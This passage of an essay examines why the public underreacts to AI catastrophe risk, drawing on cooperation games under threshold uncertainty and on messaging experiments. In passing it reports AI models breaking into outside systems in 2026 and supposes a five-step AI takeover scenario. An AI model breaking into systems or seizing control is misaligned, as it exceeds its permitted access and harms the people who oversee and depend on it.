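There seems to be no direct evidence of how common this is for AI catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, 8.8% of those who disagreed with the statement mentioned AI's benefits, which is a hint that it happens. One wrote, "I think AI technology should be embraced", which is an opinion about whether AI is desirable, not whether it is dangerous. But a person can reasonably think the benefits outweigh the risks, and some of these respondents accepted that AI needed control. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the true reasons for their answers. For example, someone who says that AI will always obey its programmers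 may have started with a feeling and found the argument afterwards.

An experiment could detect convenient doubt better than an interview could. Researchers would tell one random group that cheap safety tests could reduce the danger, and another that reducing it would require everyone to give up AI assistants. Both groups would then estimate the chance of catastrophe *if nobody took any precautions*. How demanding the remedy is doesn't affect that chance, so a lower estimate in the second group would suggest that some people doubt the danger because they don't want to give up AI assistants.

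A convenient belief can still be true. Belief in the danger can also be convenient, such as for someone who raises money to fight it.

### When nobody is mistaken

A group can fail to prevent a disaster even if every member fully understands the danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, showed how this can happen in an experiment where 400 German students played for real money in groups of ten.

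Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each, and ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

In some groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In others, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a spinning wheel determined the threshold after they had contributed.

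When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the disaster. When it was uncertain, average contributions fell from about 153 chips to 79, and disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the students cooperated just as well as with a known loss.

We can see why from the choice facing one student if the other nine all contribute a full share of what it takes to be safe:

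| Threshold | Contributes a full share | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | €32.50 | €22.75, by contributing nothing |
| Between 100 and 200 | €30.00 | €38.00 on average, by contributing only the cheap chips |

When the threshold is known, any student who contributes less than their share triggers the disaster. When it is uncertain, each expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs the student who buys it €1 and returns €0.15 in reduced risk plus a €0.05 payment, though it is worth €2 to the group as a whole. If all ten students therefore contribute only the cheap chips, the total is 100, disaster is certain and each student ends up with €20 instead of €30.

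In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to fail. By the same reasoning, they predicted that it would fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than about 16 chips.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided disaster for certain |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
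| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

The results in the top and bottom rows match those of the 2012 experiment exactly, so they may come from the same groups.

The collapse is less complete when people can watch one another over time. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play for ten rounds. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90% when the threshold was known to be $120 and 42% when it could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Other groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their chance was 61%, but there were so few groups that the improvement could be luck. Only two of the ten groups in that condition contributed enough to be completely safe, although the average group needed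 just $2 more from each person.

AI developers may face a similar problem. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, or how much safety work would be enough. A company that knew its next model would be the dangerous one would have a strong reason to stop. But if the danger could begin with any of the next ten models, even leaders who have no doubt that a catastrophe will happen might carry on, reasoning that the next model probably won't be the one that causes it and that rivals will build it anyway.

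This kind of uncertainty differs from hypothetical distance, because everyone in these games knew that falling short of the threshold would bring disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an older game that varied doubt about whether disaster would follow. Six players with €40 each had to raise €120 together, and if they failed, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. Most groups failed, including about half of those facing a 90% chance of loss.

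When the risk of loss was 10%, contributing nothing was the sensible choice. A player who contributed an equal share of €20 would keep €20, whereas a player in a group that contributed nothing would keep €36 on average. When the risk was 90%, contributing nothing would leave a player only €4 on average, so the groups that failed at that risk needed better cooperation rather than a higher estimate of the danger.

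The strategic explanation fits companies and governments better than it fits public opinion. Telling a pollster that you are worried takes no effort, so the temptation to leave the effort to others can't explain why someone reports no concern. It also doesn't easily explain opposition to a law that binds everyone, because nobody could leave the effort to others under such a law. Researchers could ask people whether they would accept a restriction if it also bound every other country and company. Those who say yes, but would do nothing alone, probably believe in the danger.

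### An invented survey of 1,000 people

Suppose that a survey of 1,000 people finds four groups. (The numbers are invented, and real polls have found more concern than this.)

- 250 have never considered the risk.
- 300 call it impossible.
- 250 put the chance at 5% or more but rank it last among the country's problems.
- 200 are concerned but have done nothing.

Suppose also that none of them has supported a modest precaution that would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.1%. Whether they are underreacting depends on the warranted probability:

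| Warranted probability | Too little concern | Too much concern | Too little response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1% | 550 to 800 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 800 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the warranted probability is one in a million, nobody is underreacting. The 300 who say "impossible" are very slightly wrong, but their calm is appropriate. The 250 who say 5% or more overestimate the danger by a factor of at least 50,000, and their response is at the right level only because they don't act on that estimate. The 200 who are concerned worry too much.

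If the chance of extinction is 1%, all 1,000 people are doing too little. The range for concern reflects the 250 who rank AI last. That chance means 80 million expected deaths, so they would need a good argument for their ranking, such as evidence that money does far more good elsewhere. At 10%, the ranking is much harder to defend. Precautions that would be too expensive at 1% also become worthwhile, so the same inaction is a larger underreaction.

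At both 1% and 10%, the people who call extinction impossible are the largest single source of underreaction, but they are only 300 of the 1,000 people surveyed. A campaign against doubt would have nothing to correct in the other 700, and it might not achieve much among the 300 either. If they all came to believe that the chance was 5%, they could still rank the problem last, as the 250 people who already believe that do. The survey can't rule this out, because none of the 450 people who already take the risk seriously, in their estimates or their worries, has acted on it.

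## How to choose a response that fits the cause

Someone who often worries about AI doesn't need another warning, but would probably welcome something useful to do. A person who is sure that a catastrophe will never happen has no interest in a list of actions until something makes them less sure. A campaign therefore can't reach both with the same leaflet.

| Cause of the weak response | What might help | What should change if it works |
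|---|---|---|
| Never considered the risk | A short, balanced introduction | The person has an estimate and a reason for it |
| Thinks it impossible without good grounds | Evidence about the particular reason they give | "Impossible" becomes a number, perhaps a very small one |
| Gives a substantial chance but treats it as zero | Help with small numbers | Concern rises while the stated chance stays the same |
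| Concerned, but sees nothing useful to do | An affordable action that could plausibly work | The person acts, whether or not they worry more |
| Ranks other problems higher | A comparison of what the same money achieves for each problem | The ranking changes, or the person can defend it |

People who reasonably think a catastrophe very unlikely are missing from the table because they aren't underreacting.

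Most experiments on messages measure worry or support for a policy. Those are the wrong measures for the cook, who might even worry less once there is something to do.

### What might help each group

Introductions to AI risk seem to make newcomers more concerned. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of attendees with little prior knowledge raised their estimate of the danger after the Harvard talk, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. In a pilot run by Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks.

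Neither result is strong evidence. The Harvard audience chose to come, neither study had a comparison group, and people in the pilot may have said what they thought Wilson wanted to hear. A survey of about 570 people by AI Impacts found a much smaller effect. Arguments for AI risk raised estimates of the risk by only 1.3% on average, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. When people also read counterarguments, their estimates fell more often than they rose. A one-sided introduction will therefore look more effective than a balanced one, but that isn't a good reason to use it.

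A reply to doubters should address their reason for doubting. Someone who believes computers only do what people tell them should hear about the AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026. That news is of little use to someone who thinks people in submarines would survive, because that is a different point and may be right.

If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% but acts as though it were zero, it may help to restate that estimate without raising it. For example, 2% is roughly the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a full pack of cards, which people know can happen. Stating the risk over a longer period can also help, since a steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 7.7% over 80 years. If the person's estimate then jumps from 2% to 10%, the comparison has changed their belief instead of helping them act on it.

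People who are already concerned may not see what they can do through politics. In focus groups by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The cook can't inspect an AI model, but can ask a candidate whether companies should have to let outsiders test their models. A law that binds every company also addresses the worry that one person's effort makes no difference.

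### Why an earlier date should do little for Jon

News that AI is arriving sooner could give Maria, who expects no catastrophe before 2080, a reason to worry now. It gives Jon no such reason, because he thinks AI will never cause a catastrophe, however soon it arrives.

Suppose Jon says "never" but really thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000. If the news convinces him that a catastrophe, if one happens at all, has an 80% chance of coming by 2050, up from 20%, his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 rises from 0.002% to 0.008%. That is four times as high but still too low to worry him. The news could affect him more if it also contained a reason to think a catastrophe possible, such as that faster progress leaves less time to test new systems.

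The nearest experiment concerns jobs. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts predicted AI could replace workers in a wide range of professions. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a control group got no timeline. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, across all 2,440 participants, earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about job losses or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. But the three groups together were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was.

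Hearing that experts expected job losses at all seems to have mattered more than hearing when, although combining three groups also makes a small effect easier to detect. On its own, only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the later date more credible. A campaigner who gives an earlier date may therefore make the audience less sure that the event will happen at all.

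### Turning "whether" into "when"

Climate researchers have tried to counter doubt by changing how forecasts express uncertainty. Forecasts usually fix the date and leave the outcome uncertain. *When, not if* (Lewandowsky and Ballard, 2014) gives the example of a sea-level rise of 50 cm, plus or minus 20 cm, by a certain date. The same forecast can instead state that the sea will rise by 50 cm, perhaps as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. The reason for the change, according to a University of Bristol statement, is that a range of outcomes invites wishful thinking, while a range of dates emphasises "when" over "if".

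In *When, not if*, Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015) tested this with statements and graphs about temperature, sea level, ocean acidity and Arctic ice. People who saw a fixed outcome with an uncertain date thought the threat was more serious and were more likely to encourage action against it. In a separate game with a simulated economy, described in the 2014 summary, players also spent more on prevention when the timing of a disaster was uncertain than when its size was.

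Two later studies did not find the effect of the wording. Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019), whose team included the two original researchers, report both in *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?*. They point out that the 2015 experiment used only the 189 people who passed every attention check. Its introductory text was also about 270 words long in the conventional version and about 120 in the new one, so the new version may simply have been easier to read.

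Their first study recruited 513 Americans and used shorter texts with only the temperature and sea-level forecasts. Some participants saw projections for around 2035 and others for the 2060s and 2070s. Neither the wording nor the date significantly affected how certain or concerned people were. Among the most attentive participants who saw the later dates, average concern was 5.86 out of 9 with either wording. Certainty was slightly *lower* when the outcome was fixed, at 5.64 compared with 6.02.

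The second study was preregistered and used five invented diseases, with no graphs. In one version, between 9 and 14 of every 100 adults in Africa would have "Laerosis" by 2027. In the other, the figure would reach 12 of every 100 between 2025 and 2030. Each of the 214 participants read about all five diseases, with the wording chosen at random each time. For the uncertain date and the uncertain outcome, respectively, average certainty was 5.81 and 5.76, and average concern was 5.78 and 5.73. These data were about eleven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

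Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues had expected to confirm the effect, and small pilot studies had supported it, but they now regard the pilot results as noise. Neither study repeated the economic game, so that result still comes from a single study.

Even if the wording had worked, nobody could honestly use it for an AI catastrophe. The two climate forecasts describe the same projected rise in sea level, which will reach 50 cm eventually if the projection is right. But if a catastrophe has a 5% chance of ever happening, saying that it *will* happen between 2040 and 2080 turns 5% into 100%. An honest forecast would be "there is a 5% chance that it ever happens, and if it does, it will probably be between 2040 and 2080", which gives people just as much reason to doubt that it will happen at all.

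### Counting the years left

A smaller change in wording has worked better. *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) compared stating a date, such as "by 2030", with stating the time left, such as "in 7 years".

| What the researchers measured | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| How long it feels until the Amazon becomes a savannah (1 = very short, 7 = very long) | 2.46 | 2.17 |
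| Readers who opened a news alert about drought | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| People who chose to help endangered bears rather than turtles | 41% | 54% |

The news alert went to 23,035 users of a real news service. The 295 people who chose between the animals knew that one of their choices would direct a $100 donation. In another experiment, the wording made the time feel shorter when the bears faced extinction but had no clear effect when they were going to stay healthy. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) announced the published version of the research in July. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* attributes the effect to a sense that time is counting down.

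Stating the time left looks more reliable than presenting a catastrophe as a question of when rather than whether, mainly because its effect has appeared in several experiments and in real behaviour. The effect on real behaviour was modest, though, at about six extra clicks per 1,000 alerts.

The finding concerns only distance in time. Every message about a threat presented it as something that would happen or that current trends led to, and none of the experiments measured whether people believed it. Telling Jon "in 24 years" should therefore work no better than telling him "by 2050". Giving the number of years could help with Maria, but her date, 2080, is 54 years away, and the longest wait Tetik and Faro tested for an environmental threat was 41 years.

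### Headlines about extinction and messages about jobs

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested warnings about AI itself in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risk, another read five about present harms such as bias, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. A control group read none.

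Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about AI's present harms, which is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms.

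The headlines' effect on doubt is less clear. For the capability question, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone could give a higher rating after moving from "impossible" to "possible but very unlikely", or from "unlikely" to "likely".

The ratings in the third experiment fit the hypothesis about doubt fairly well. Participants thought existential disasters were much less likely than present harms, but rated the impact about the same if either occurred. However, the likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so people who expected a disaster later would also have given a low answer. Rating human extinction as no more significant than biased software is also odd, and some participants may not have taken the question literally.

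Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from the public's weak reaction to extinction that campaigners should talk about concrete harms instead. They showed each person 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and want to mobilise the public, so they have a stake in finding a message that works, and they wrote or chose the messages they tested.

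A bigger limitation is that this method only ranks messages against one another. It can show that people prefer a message about jobs to one about extinction, but it can't show whether either would get anyone to write to a politician. Agreeing with a message about jobs also doesn't make people believe in a catastrophe. Jon could sign a petition about AI and employment without changing his mind about extinction.

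Some advocates hope that anger about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. That could work for a rule such as independent testing of AI models, which might catch both kinds of problem. It seems less likely to work for retraining schemes. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, greater concern about unemployment didn't change people's policy preferences.

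### Telling people what experts believe

No one seems to have run a randomised experiment in which they told people what AI experts believe about catastrophe and measured the effect. Menon and Zhang came closest, but the expert predictions in their study were about job losses.

Unlike climate campaigners, AI campaigners can't say that nearly all scientists agree, because experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 10%. An honest message would have to give that range and a typical figure, such as an expert panel's 2026 median estimate of a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

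Such a message might raise some people's estimates and lower others'. Jon would learn that many informed people don't call the event impossible. But the median American in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, who put the chance of *extinction* by 2100 at about 15%, would learn that the typical expert is less pessimistic. A campaign would count a drop in that person's estimate as a failure, although the evidence might support the lower estimate.

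### Stories about one's own life

*The As-If Machine*, the paper on AI-assisted stories, reports the strongest effects on closeness. Participants gave some details about themselves, and the system wrote the opening of a story in which a policy risk affected their lives. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the AI suggested phrases.

In the first experiment (1,007 people), the story was about the participant facing a 14-month wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding. In the second (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Neither story was about AI catastrophe. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

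| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Attitudes to science funding moved less, and the researchers suspect this is because people already had settled views on it. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and people's ideology predicted their views on it better. Attitudes also moved more among people who knew little about the topic.

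The experiments measured "closeness" quite narrowly. Participants reported whether they could imagine the effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. In the satellite experiment, they also reported whether an attack felt abstract or concrete. No question covered how likely the event was or when it would come, so the experiments can't show whether hypothetical or temporal distance fell. A person could give the highest rating to every statement while thinking the event would never happen.

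Detail also put some people off. In the satellite experiment, 37% of substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Another 17% were that it described personal disruption without explaining how the attack caused it or what policy could do. A story about AI catastrophe would have to deal with both problems, because Jon already thinks it sounds like a film. The researchers measured everything straight after the writing, so we don't know whether the effects last.

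### When a good story replaces evidence

The main danger is that a vivid scenario can make an event seem more likely without providing any evidence about how likely it is. For instance, imagining the concrete symptoms of a disease seems to make people think they are more likely to catch it.

Adding detail to a story should usually make us think it less likely. Suppose a story about an AI takeover has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Adding a particular company and a particular power station makes the story even less likely, however real it feels. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a detailed story as more likely than the general event it is an example of.

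Campaigners may be tempted to exploit the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend doing so. They acknowledge that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, but they still recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories may attract attention, but using them is a bad way to make concern match the evidence, even if the campaign turns out to be right about the danger.

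The software behind the personalised stories could make the problem worse, because it works for any topic its operator chooses. One example set-up in *The As-If Machine* is a world where gravity stops working. The researchers warn that someone could use such a system to make an invented risk feel personal.

Newcomers' strong reactions are hard to interpret for the same reason. People who know little about a topic should change their minds the most because they have the most to learn, but they would also do so if they simply believed whatever they heard last.

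People are sometimes right to find a catastrophe more likely after hearing a story about one. Jon may think a catastrophe is impossible because he can't see how software could kill anyone, and a story that describes a plausible way gives him new information. A good test has to separate the effect of that information from the effect of the story's vividness.

### A trial that would detect the problem

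Researchers could test stories about a well-supported risk and a poorly supported one. The first might be an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a large hospital's computers for a week. The second might be a phone app that puts its users into a coma with a hidden sound. Both are unfamiliar and frightening, but the evidence for the first is far better.

For each risk, one random group would read nothing. Another would read a plain account of how the event could happen and how good the evidence is. A third would read the same facts as a vivid story about their own family. Everyone would then give the chance of the event in the next ten years, say how worried they were, and explain their answer. Here is one set of invented results:

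| Average stated chance | Hospital attack | Coma app |
|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 20% | 2% |
| Plain account | 35% | 1% |
| Vivid story with the same facts | 45% | 9% |

The plain account worked well because it raised belief in the well-supported risk and lowered belief in the other. The story raised belief in both, leaving it 10 and 8 percentage points higher than the plain account did, although it added no evidence. A campaigner who tested the story only on the hospital attack would see belief rise from 20% to 45% and conclude that people had understood the danger.

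Stories would pass the test if people gave about the same probabilities after reading them as after reading the plain account. Stories could still be worth using if people then remembered the facts better or did more about the well-supported risk.

Averages can hide a few extreme answers, so the researchers should also compare the share of people who put the chance at 1% or more. They would need about 770 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 4,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 20% to 26%. Before the readers of the coma story left, the researchers would also have to tell them that nobody has any evidence for such an app, so only the hospital groups could be used to test fairly, a month later, whether the effect had lasted.

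AI catastrophe can't be either of the two test risks, because experts disagree too much about how well supported it is. It could be a third topic in the same trial, with its own three groups. If vivid stories raised belief in the coma app, a similar rise for AI catastrophe wouldn't suggest that people had weighed the evidence. If stories passed the test for both risks, it would be more reasonable to think that people who changed their minds about AI had learned something.
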